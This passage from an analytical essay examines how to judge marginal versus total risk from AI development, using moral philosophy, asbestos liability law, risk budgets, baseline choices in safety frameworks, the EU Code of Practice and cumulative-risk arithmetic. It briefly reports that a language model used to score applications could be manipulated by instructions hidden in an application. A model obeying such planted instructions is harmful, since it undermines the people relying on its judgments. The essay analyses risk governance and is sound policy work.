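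Parfit thought this absurd and listed it among five mistakes in moral mathematics. He argued that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) discusses the same puzzle with five men stabbing Julius Caesar. A lone assassin would plainly be a murderer. If each of the five could escape blame because the other four would have been enough to kill Caesar, then a murderer could escape blame by recruiting accomplices.

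It is a mistake to ignore very small chances, very small effects or effects too small to notice. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, one would happen fairly soon, because these chances add up across a reactor's many parts and many days of operation.

The remaining mistake is to divide the total among the contributors. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. A fifth person could join the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each of five rescuers gets credit for twenty lives, the fifth should join, even though the four don't need help and the other ten people will die. Defenders of marginal risk can use this example too, because it shows that someone who thinks only about a share of a large total may neglect a smaller good that nobody else will do.

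Parfit's remedy needs a rule for deciding whose acts belong to the set. He proposed that the group responsible for a harm is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This excludes irrelevant people. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is excluded because a change by X and Y would have been enough.

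The rule has trouble with other cases. Parfit noticed that if five people stand on the platform when four are enough, one person leaving would make no difference, but any two leaving would. There are ten such pairs, so there is no single smallest group. Or suppose one shop sold both gunmen their bullets and could have prevented the murder by refusing. The smallest group is then the shopkeeper alone, which excludes both gunmen. Likewise, if a single chip company could have stopped all three AI developers by refusing to supply them, the smallest group would be that company alone.

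Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests a better way to pick out the members, which is to include each act that has its own causal connection to the harm. Each gunman's shot tended to cause the victim's death, even though neither made the difference, so both gunmen count as members no matter who sold the bullets. This test also suits AI developers fairly well, because each is building something that could cause the disaster by itself, and we can say that of a developer without first deciding who belongs to the industry.

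### Blame and pointless sacrifice

Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) holds that the gunmen acted wrongly together but that neither acted wrongly individually, if "wrong" refers only to an act's actual consequences. Each man can still be blamed. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing someone. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong earlier, when the death was not yet overdetermined, by making the other more likely to fire.

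If a company promises to keep up with its rivals, the promise may persuade them that they have to keep going too. Once all of them are training dangerous models, any one of them can say that its own model makes no difference, even though its promise may have helped to bring that situation about.

The hardest case is one with no agreement, where everyone is certain that the others will act. Parfit thought that if people lose nothing by holding back, they should still do it if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If they would lose something and there is no such chance, holding back is a pointless sacrifice and makes the outcome slightly worse. A company makes such a sacrifice if it gives up its revenue and its safety research while its rivals carry on exactly as before.

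This objection succeeds only if the chance is close to zero. In the example of the three developers who succeed or fail together, one that stops alone prevents nothing. But if there is a 1% chance that both of the others follow, stopping reduces the expected risk by 0.72 percentage points, or about 58 million expected deaths. *Reasons and Persons* adds a duty that holds even when stopping alone would be useless. Someone who makes the best choice given what the others do may still have failed if he could have persuaded the whole group to do something better.

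In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in the collective act that causes it, even if their own contribution made no difference. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if any one bomber had been absent, but each crew intentionally took part in the raid, so Kutz held that its members were accountable for the result.

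Kutz's principle applies well to the staff of a single AI company. An engineer whom the company could easily replace is still working towards its goals. The principle applies less well between rival companies, because they have no common project. Kutz treated harms such as pollution separately, because the people who cause them aren't trying to do anything together.

*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter on the same puzzle, also bases wrongness on the intentions of the people who act, and rejects Parfit's appeal to the effects of the group. On this view, the gunmen clearly act wrongly, but it is harder to fault a developer who sincerely hopes to cure diseases and regards the danger as an unwanted side effect. Critics who want to hold such a developer responsible therefore need to argue that it knowingly or carelessly exposes people to danger, which doesn't require a bad intention.

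### Who pays when nobody can prove the cause

The House of Lords had to settle a practical version of this question in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). Several men had each developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after more than one employer had wrongly exposed them to asbestos dust. Doctors couldn't tell whether one fibre or many had triggered the disease, or which employer's dust the fibres came from. A claimant in a civil case must normally show that the defendant probably caused the injury. If two employers had exposed a man equally, each could argue that the chance it had caused his cancer was no better than even.

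The Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning, and the families lost, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision. According to the Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, Lord Bingham said that a ruling for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law". The claimants could recover damages from employers who had negligently increased the risk, even though nobody could prove which employer had caused the disease.

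In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament overrode that ruling for mesothelioma the same year. Under the present rule, as the UK Supreme Court states it, everyone who negligently exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is "jointly and severally" liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

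Suppose a widow is owed £300,000, and her husband breathed equally dusty air for twenty years at firm A and ten at firm B. On B's reading of the ordinary rule, B pays nothing because A was the likelier source. Under *Barker*, A pays £200,000 and B pays £100,000, so if A is bankrupt she gets only £100,000. Under the present rule she can collect all £300,000 from B, which may then try to recover A's share. The law has moved the risk of an insolvent or missing wrongdoer from the victim to the other wrongdoers.

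If AI companies faced liability of this kind, each might have to pay for a disaster to which a reckless rival had also contributed. Companies could still use the rival as an excuse, but they would also have a reason to press for better conduct across the industry.

The comparison has limits. In *Fairchild* the employers had all broken a duty of care, so the case doesn't show that a careful company must answer for the careless ones. Probably only some of the dust had caused each man's cancer, and the difficulty was proving which. With the two gunmen the cause is known, but the shots were more than enough to produce the harm. Courts also act after an injury, when someone is left to sue and a company can pay. For a catastrophe that kills millions, people need a rule that applies beforehand.

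### A fair system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson, who also described the sheer size fallacy, starts from the assumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. He accepts that other considerations sometimes override this right, and asks when they do.

Allowing any risk whose benefits outweigh it would be too permissive, because one person could then face danger entirely for another's benefit. But requiring that the benefits outweigh the risk for each person exposed would be too strict. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing when a stranger drives past, so this rule could stop all car traffic and almost every other use of technology.

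Hansson takes a middle position based on exchanging risks. You are allowed to drive near me because I am allowed to drive near you, and we both benefit from the arrangement. People can also exchange different risks. A factory near your home may pollute your air to make something you never buy, while a distant factory pollutes someone else's air to make something you do buy.

But a society could satisfy this condition and still give the dangerous jobs to a lower class that gains very little in return. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the risk belongs to a fair arrangement for sharing risks across society, and if that arrangement benefits the person exposed.

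Under this rule, it isn't enough for an AI company to show that it adds little to the total risk. If a loss-of-control disaster would kill everyone, a fisherman in a country with no AI industry faces the same danger as an investor in San Francisco, and that danger comes from all the companies together. The companies therefore owe him an explanation of what he gets from AI development as a whole and whether his share is fair. Better medicine might be part of that explanation if it reaches him, but a rise in the companies' share prices would not be.

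Hansson's rule can permit AI development. If the total risk were one in a billion and the benefits were large and widely shared, most people would probably consider the system fair. At a total risk of 72%, no plausible benefit would be enough. The rule doesn't specify where between these figures the limit lies, and Hansson presents it as a preliminary proposal that still needs precise terms. One company can't make the system fair by itself, so the rule is more useful to a government designing the system than to a company deciding what to do under a bad one.

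### Limits for the whole industry

Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

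*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would sort systems into categories by how likely and how severe the harm is, with safeguards for each category fixed in advance. The highest category would be "unacceptable", and developers shouldn't deploy a system they can't bring out of that category. *Risk Tiers* also points out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, and that governments have so far let those companies decide how much risk is too much.

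A limit on each source doesn't by itself limit the total. A hundred sources that each stay just below 1 in 10,000 a year together carry a risk of nearly 1 in 100. To control the total, a government would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. Suppose it allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and there are ten developers. If their risks are independent, each may impose a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If an eleventh developer enters, at least one of the ten has to accept a lower limit.

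Such a budget would reverse the effect of a competitor clause, because a careless rival would leave less of the budget for the company. This protects the public better, but it can punish the wrong company. If one developer used the entire budget, the other nine would have to stop. A fair regulator would have to stop the careless developer first, but it may have no power over a developer in another country.

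Someone would also have to measure the risk. By a standard statistical rule, after *N* independent years of operation without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/*N*. Showing this way that a developer's yearly risk is under 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 years of safe operation, or 30,000 years if ten developers combined their records. The calculation also assumes that the models stay the same, but companies replace them every few months.

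Aviation engineers can estimate risk without waiting for many crashes because they understand how an aircraft works well enough to test components and calculate how failures might combine. Caputo and colleagues think such estimates are feasible for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where there are good records and small incidents will probably come before large ones. They find even the severity of loss of control hard to estimate. Where numbers would be too uncertain to use, they recommend working through detailed scenarios.

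AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, the levels of ability at which their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly reflects whether harm is possible and often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely. For example, a model that can explain how to build a weapon is more dangerous where many people want one and can buy the materials.

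Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of an essay series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The essay reviews five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated December 2023 to March 2025. The companies list the dangers they can foresee and plan for each one, but none sets out a way to estimate the total risk, including the chance that its tests miss a dangerous ability or that nobody has thought of the danger. OpenAI's framework accepted continued development of models rated "high" risk, but no company gave a figure for the risk it would accept after applying its safeguards.

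Part of this is out of date, since Anthropic now has to weigh risks against benefits in its Risk Reports. But the company's policy doesn't promise a level of safety, so an outsider still can't use it to say when the total risk has become too high.

Collman and colleagues argue that responsible engineers put a number on their uncertainty and revise it as they learn more, even if the number is a guess, as a company might object that it would be. NASA, for example, often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would halt. A published guess gives critics something definite to dispute, but it could also give false comfort, especially when the company making it profits from a low one. Outside estimates would help, and so would a range wide enough to show how little anyone knows.

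Small additions to risk are also hard to measure, so these difficulties don't settle the matter in favour of marginal risk. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Five more people fall ill, but nobody can distinguish them from the hundred who would have fallen ill anyway, or even tell from the total that the chemical did harm. A company that finds no added risk in its own records may have missed an increase this small.

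## Which baseline to compare a new step with

Even a company that could detect an increase that small would first have to choose a baseline, and this choice alone can determine whether a new step passes.

Suppose a safety rule forbids releasing any AI model that makes a certain kind of attack more than 15% likelier to succeed. To test a new model, researchers ask 1,000 amateurs to plan the attack on paper with its help, and experts judge that 120 of the plans would work. Other groups of 1,000 try the same task with different tools.

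| Baseline | Plans that work | Increase with the new model | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 50 | 140% | How much danger has AI added? |
| The best tools of 2023 | 60 | 100% | How far have things moved since a chosen date? |
| The company's previous model | 100 | 20% | Is the company's own product getting more dangerous? |
| A rival's current model | 115 | 4% | Can attackers already get nearly the same help elsewhere? |
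| The world without the release | A forecast | Depends on the forecast | What would this decision change? |

The company may release the model if it uses the rival's model as its baseline, but not if it uses any of the first three.

No experiment can measure what the figure would be without the release. If the rival keeps selling its model and every attacker can use it, the figure is 115 and the new model adds 4%. If the rival is about to install filters that would cut its figure to 70, the new model adds 71%. If a third company will publish an equally capable model next month anyway, the release adds to the danger for one month. A rival's current model is therefore only a rough substitute for what would happen without the release.

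Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a possible baseline. It suits accidents better than attacks. For example, a hospital choosing an AI to read scans wants to know whether it misses more tumours than radiologists do. Traditional risk managers mostly compare a product's risk before and after safeguards, so they don't have to decide which other products to count. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use several baselines.

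A rule's wording can leave the choice of baseline open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a model as an important risk if it significantly helps non-experts create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". The same model could cross that threshold if those resources are textbooks and search engines, but not if they also include last year's chatbots.

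### Ten steps of 10%

The baseline matters more when the steps repeat. Suppose each new model raises expected harm by 10% over the one before, and a regulator allows up to 15% above the baseline. If harm starts at $H_0$, then after $n$ models it is

$$H_n = H_0 \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

| Model | Harm (start = 100) | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
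| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If the regulator uses a moving baseline and compares each model with the previous one, all ten pass, although harm ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began. With a baseline fixed at the start, the second model fails. Ten models that each used the full 15% would also have passed under the moving baseline, and they would have multiplied the harm by about four.

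A developer can also exploit a moving baseline by dividing a large step into small ones. A model that is 21% more dangerous than the last would exceed the limit, but the developer could first release a version that is 10% more dangerous and then compare the full model with that version. Stating the limit as an amount of harm rather than a percentage slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If each model added 10 units to the original 100, the tenth would bring the total to 200.

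*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes the same choice. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The term "pre-AI" is a little imprecise, since millions of people were using chatbots in 2023. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently say which kind of baseline they used. They warn that with post-AI baselines, the risk added by each model can look acceptable while the combined risk from all the models becomes unacceptable.

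The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has the same worry. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for small increases that each stay below a threshold but add up to a large one. It adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model. In the example, a reckless company might double the harm from 100 to 200 in one release, and the 15% rule would then let the next company go up to 230.

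The forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline. Companies might be unable to keep to one without industry-wide or international standards, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment makes a biological attack 20% more likely than in 2023. A rule that compares today's total danger with that of 2023 would then block a harmless new model. The regulator can avoid this by comparing today's danger with what it would be if people had only the AI models of 2023.

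Comparing every new step with the same fixed date doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the total harm. Suppose ten companies each release a chatbot whose bad medical advice injures 10 people a year, in a country that had 100 such injuries in 2023. If each company compares only its own chatbot with 2023, each finds a 10% rise and passes, but the number of injuries has doubled. To catch this, someone has to compare the combined effect of all the new models with the world before them. The problem is smaller for misuse, because an attacker may need only the best available model, and the others add little.

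### What the companies compare with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a fixed baseline. One of its capability thresholds concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could be at least as destructive as Covid-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to do. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

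The footnote fixes the baseline at the AI models of 2023, so a rival's release can't hide the danger of later ones. Suppose that in 2026 another company publishes a model that can replace those specialists. If the baseline included that model, the team would no longer need to recruit anyone, and no later model could cross the threshold, however capable it was. With the 2023 baseline, later models that can replace the specialists still cross it. Read literally, the footnote fixes only the AI models, so the team can use today's laboratory equipment.

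The same policy has a less obvious fixed baseline in its threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing the research. Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. If it compared each year with the one before, progress could speed up by 50% a year and never count as doubling, even though it would be 2.25 times as fast after two years.

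These baselines determine when Anthropic says a model has become dangerous. When it decides whether to go ahead, it may also consider what rivals are doing, under the special procedure described earlier. Its earlier commitment to an acceptable level of absolute risk needed no baseline. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that commitment to the first version of the policy.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare their models with tools that exist at the time, so their baselines can change while the text of their frameworks stays the same. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, which was a natural comparison in February 2025, but "existing tools" could equally mean a free AI agent that didn't exist then.

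Google DeepMind has changed which models it uses for comparison. Its February 2025 framework, as quoted by the forum, let it adjust a model's protection against theft if the model was about as capable as others that were widely available and "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Excerpts in Williams and colleagues show that by September the provision referred instead to publicly available models with weaker security. The earlier wording at least required the comparison models to have a clean record. But a clean record is modest evidence when the models are only a few months old, and the word "demonstrably" makes the requirement even easier to meet.

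Critics would exclude most other AI models from the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with standard tools such as internet searches. It rejects comparing a new model with all available models, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and people can do significant harm with them. A developer might reply that one more such model would therefore change little. That may be true of a particular release, but as a general rule it would mean that each failure to control a model weakens the case for controlling the next.

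### Measuring a difference without the right answer

The best practical argument for comparing a system with its predecessor is that people can often measure a difference when they can't measure either total. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Often nobody knows how accurate the old process was. For example, a court that keeps defendants in custody never finds out what they would have done if released.

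The method compares the new system with the old one separately on safety, fairness, privacy, cost and other dimensions. Evaluators estimate the differences in up to three ways. They can test whether each system gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or rephrased, compare how well the systems do the job, or have the systems compete in simple games, such as trying to persuade each other. The new system counts as better overall only if it does no worse on every dimension the evaluators chose and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators call the two systems incomparable and say what further tests might resolve the conflict.

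Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ too much. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two with a language model. When the researchers had applications scored ten times, the human scores and the model's scores were both stable, but at systematically different levels. The model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's less often than two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. The model made the process faster, but it seemed to favour large suppliers slightly and could be manipulated by instructions hidden in an application.

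With these findings, the organisation knows what to watch, but not whether the AI's judgments are better or worse. If the human reviewers share a prejudice, an AI that disagrees with them might be an improvement, since agreeing would repeat their mistake. A system can also make the same mistake consistently.

Chen and colleagues state openly their main assumption that the existing human process has a tolerable level of risk. This is fair for an office that has assessed applications for years without a major failure, but much less fair for a powerful AI model released a few months ago, because people disagree about whether the risk from such models is tolerable. The office is also replacing one reviewer with another, as in the rail rule, while a new AI model is often used alongside the old ones.

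Errors also compound when developers compare each new model only with the one before it. If ten developers in a row each report a 10% rise in harm and the true figure is 12%, each report looks nearly right. But after ten models, total harm is 3.1 times the original level, not the 2.6 times that the reports imply. Anyone who wants to know the total therefore has to measure it directly against the starting point from time to time.

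Comparing a new step with a fixed baseline becomes harder as the baseline gets older. In 2030, researchers who want to test amateurs with the tools of 2023 will need volunteers who haven't learned anything relevant from newer models, as well as working copies of the old ones. Developers who want to keep a fixed baseline usable should preserve the old models and run the control experiments early.

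### The European rule

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a compromise. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lets them save work by comparing a new model with an older one, but only if the older one meets certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text of these conditions.

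The developer first needs a "safe reference model" for the particular risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control:

- The model was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with the developer's own models. With someone else's, it does so only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
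- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm and knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer may ignore a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

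A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the AI Office otherwise requires for the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. In return, the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

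*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus, the strongest, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the two weaker models and do little extra testing. This comparison is sensible because evaluators have limited time and a weaker version of a safe model is unlikely to be dangerous.

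Under this rule, unlike a competitor clause, the reference model's existence is not enough. A reckless rival's model would rarely qualify, since the developer normally can't inspect it and would have good reason to doubt its safety. The ten models in the earlier example would not qualify by comparison either, if each increase in harm came from stronger dangerous abilities. Each would need the full assessment. The developer can go ahead with any model, even a similarly safe one, only if it judges the model's overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin.

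One weakness is that models already on the market in July 2025 can serve as references without having passed the Code's full assessment, so an unrecognised danger in one of them could carry over to its successors. Another is that a series of "minor" gains could add up if a developer compared each model with the last. The requirement that newer reference models complete the full assessment seems to limit the second problem, but keeping the same reference model is safer than replacing it with each release.

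The Code exempts a model from its commitment to protect against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, whether or not that open model is safe. A thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free download. But this baseline rises as open models improve, so more models become exempt. If the best open models stay about three months behind the best closed ones, as Raschka estimates, a leading closed model could become exempt within months of its release. Williams and colleagues note that it is less clear whether the Code permits similar comparisons with rivals for safeguards against other dangers.

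### What the decision can change

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't undo the models that others have already released, so it makes sense to ask what its own release would change. A fixed baseline can give the wrong answer to that question. Suppose harm has risen from 100 to 259, and a company has a safer model that would replace the existing ones and bring harm down to 200. The new model fails badly against the original baseline because harm would still be double the starting level, but blocking it would leave people worse off.

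A fixed baseline can also restrain only the companies that promise to respect it. Suppose ten companies are each about to release one of the ten models, and only the second has made that promise. If it stops and the other nine each still add 10%, harm reaches 2.36 times the starting level instead of 2.59. The second company has prevented some harm, but it has given up its place in the market and the total is still far over the limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards as strict as those of the current "ecosystem", meaning the whole industry, and share enough information for others to check. This would discourage any developer from doing less than the rest, but they could all become more lenient together. Even unchanged safeguards might allow more harm as the models become more capable.

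A government with authority over all ten companies faces a different comparison. If it sets the rule before the first release, it can choose between a world with all ten models and a world with only one, so its decision affects close to the whole 159% rise. A fixed baseline therefore describes what a government can change if it acts early enough, as the moving baseline does for a single company. A government that acts only after thousands of people have downloaded the models is in much the same position as the company.

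This partly explains why companies that defend a release by citing its marginal risk disagree with critics, such as Krueger, who object to marginal risk as a general standard.

### Reporting both

Developers could publish both comparisons. The developer of the tenth model would then have to report that the model raises harm by 10% over what is already available, and that harm is now 159% above its original level. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use and be more open about what drives the risk. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to report results against every baseline they have declared, with a short summary of marginal risk at each release. Anthropic has partly moved towards publishing both comparisons by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks.

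Reporting both figures would end disputes that arise only because people mean different things by "added risk". It would also show slow drift while there was still time to respond. But readers would still have to decide what to do when the figures conflict. If a model has to pass both tests at 15%, the second model fails, just as it would under the fixed baseline alone. If it only has to pass one of them, all ten models pass.

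A regulator could combine the two baselines differently, by allowing steps of up to 15% until total harm reaches twice its starting level. Seven models would then pass, bringing harm to 1.95 times the starting level, and the eighth would fail. The eighth developer could fairly ask why it should have to stop when the first seven caused nearly all the harm, and the regulator couldn't answer from either baseline. Alaga and Chen's remaining recommendation, that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, also requires somebody to choose such a ceiling.

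## Whether small permitted steps add up to an unacceptable risk

The eighth developer's complaint depends on the assumption that if seven steps of a given size were permissible, an eighth of the same size must be too. This reasoning would permit any total amount of risk if it were repeated often enough.

Everyday rules often permit each member of a series without permitting the whole series. For example, any one tablet in a packet may be safe for a patient who shouldn't swallow all of them tonight. The problem there is easy to explain because the later tablets are more dangerous than the first. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when the next step looks acceptable no matter how many came before it.

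### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can also try out other settings during a weekly trial period, so he knows how the higher settings feel.

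Each advance seems to give him money without making him worse off. After 1,000 weeks, or a little over 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

One explanation is that many of the advances were bad bargains. Richard Chappell (2016) argues for this in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer*. Suppose $1 million does not make up for 100 equal increases in pain. Then, on average, $10,000 does not make up for one increase. If the first few were worth it because the man was poor and needed the money, the later ones must have been worse bargains than average. An increase in pain can matter even if nobody notices it, just as a stolen bean matters in Glover's story of the bandits.

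Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think that the self-torturer's pattern of choices is irrational if he never stops, although no single choice has to be. They compare him with someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop the author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more will never write the book. The author has to work often enough, though not at any particular moment. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, but he may stop at any of several settings, even though one more advance would always look worthwhile.

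They support this with the case of Barry, who has mild back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. It seems obvious that he may accept. So an increase can be reasonable on its own and still belong to a series that somebody has to end.

Chappell replies that the amount of pain is what matters, so it would be strange to accept a rise from 0 to 19 units but resist a smaller one from 19 to 25 because it crosses the vague boundary of a "relatively pain-free life". In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson also argues that their solution fails for the self-torturer and most other vague projects.

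Whichever side of this dispute is right, the fact that each step passed a test doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable, so a regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute. If Chappell is right, a test that passes every step in a ruinous series must have passed some bad steps. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the test's result may be correct for every step and still not reveal what is wrong with the series.

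The self-torturer's position is simpler than an AI company's, because he is the only one who turns the dial and the only one who suffers. Suppose instead that ten people take turns, each keeping the money from their own advances, and the current runs through everyone in town. If one of the ten stops, the others can still turn the dial, and most of the people in pain receive nothing. Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution relies on one person who can look at the whole pattern and decide that it has gone far enough, but ten rivals need an agreement or a government to do that.

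The harm from AI is also uncertain. The self-torturer can try a higher setting before he commits to it, but a developer can't try out a catastrophe and then undo it.

### Chances that add up

Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking as an example of uncertain harm. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer. The thousandth cigarette is then exactly as risky as the first. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a smoker whose preferences stay the same should smoke either always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since a person can sensibly smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

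If each step has a chance $p$ of disaster, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ steps is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% over ten steps and 18% over twenty, and it passes 50% at the 69th step. But for someone who has survived 68 steps, the next one still carries a risk of only 1%.

A defender of judging steps separately can point out that the benefits add up too. Let each step bring a benefit $b$, and let a disaster cost $L$ and end the series. A single step is worth taking if $b$ is larger than $pL$. Since the expected number of steps taken is $P_n/p$, the expected gain from the whole series is

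$$\frac{P_n}{p}\,(b-pL)$$

This is positive whenever a single step is worth taking, even if a disaster is almost certain in the end.

The calculation changes if a disaster also destroys the earlier gains. Suppose a quiz show contestant wins $1,000 for each round she survives, with a 1% chance each time of losing everything. In the first round she has nothing to lose. Once she has $99,000, the next round offers a 99% chance of another $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $99,000. The expected gain and the expected loss are both $990, so on average she gains nothing by playing on, even though the chance of losing is the same as in the first round. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would likewise take away whatever people had gained from earlier models. The calculation also ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, which Hansson's fairness requirement takes into account.

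David Krueger pointed out that a developer can get around any limit on a single step by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, as with the 15% rule described earlier. A limit of 2% risk per step would block one step with a 10% risk but allow ten steps of about 1.05% each, which carry the same total risk.

### Learning between steps

The total stays at 10% only if nobody learns anything along the way. Someone who takes ten small steps can study what happened after each one, repair the faults and stop if the signs are bad, while someone who takes a single large step can do none of this. This is the best argument for small steps. If the risk starts at 1% and the lessons halve it each time, the total over any number of steps stays below

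$$1\% + 0.5\% + 0.25\% + \dots = 2\%$$

AI companies call this approach iterative deployment. They release a model, watch how people use and misuse it, fix what they can, and then release a stronger one. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early example. A developer can't foresee everything that millions of users will try. Gradual releases also give other people time to adapt, so that banks can improve their fraud checks and teachers can change their exams while the models are still fairly weak. If a company kept its models secret for years and then released a very powerful one, everyone would have to adapt at once.

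How much this helps depends on how fast the risk falls. In each row below, the first step carries a 1% risk.

| Risk of each step compared with the last | Total after ten steps | Total if the steps never end |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth higher | 14.8% | Certain |
| The same | 9.6% | Certain |
| 1% lower | 9.2% | 63% |
| A tenth lower | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Half | 2.0% | 2.0% |

These percentages are relative to the previous step's risk, so "a tenth lower" means a fall from 1% to 0.9%. The lessons must also reduce the risk by more than each model's new abilities raise it. If the risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth at each step, the cumulative risk passes one half at the 22nd step.

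Developers also have to learn from each release in time to apply the lessons to later ones. If a company releases a new model every two months but needs six months to understand a failure, it will have released about three more models by then. The argument for iterative deployment is therefore a good reason to prefer small steps to large ones, provided the developer waits for the results and is willing to stop.

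### The climb argument

Even a developer that learns from each step may only be delaying a disaster until its models are more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall and, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that the same applies to AI if a serious failure is certain, a failure is worse when the system is more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first one. They mean the argument as a puzzle, and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which assumption is false.

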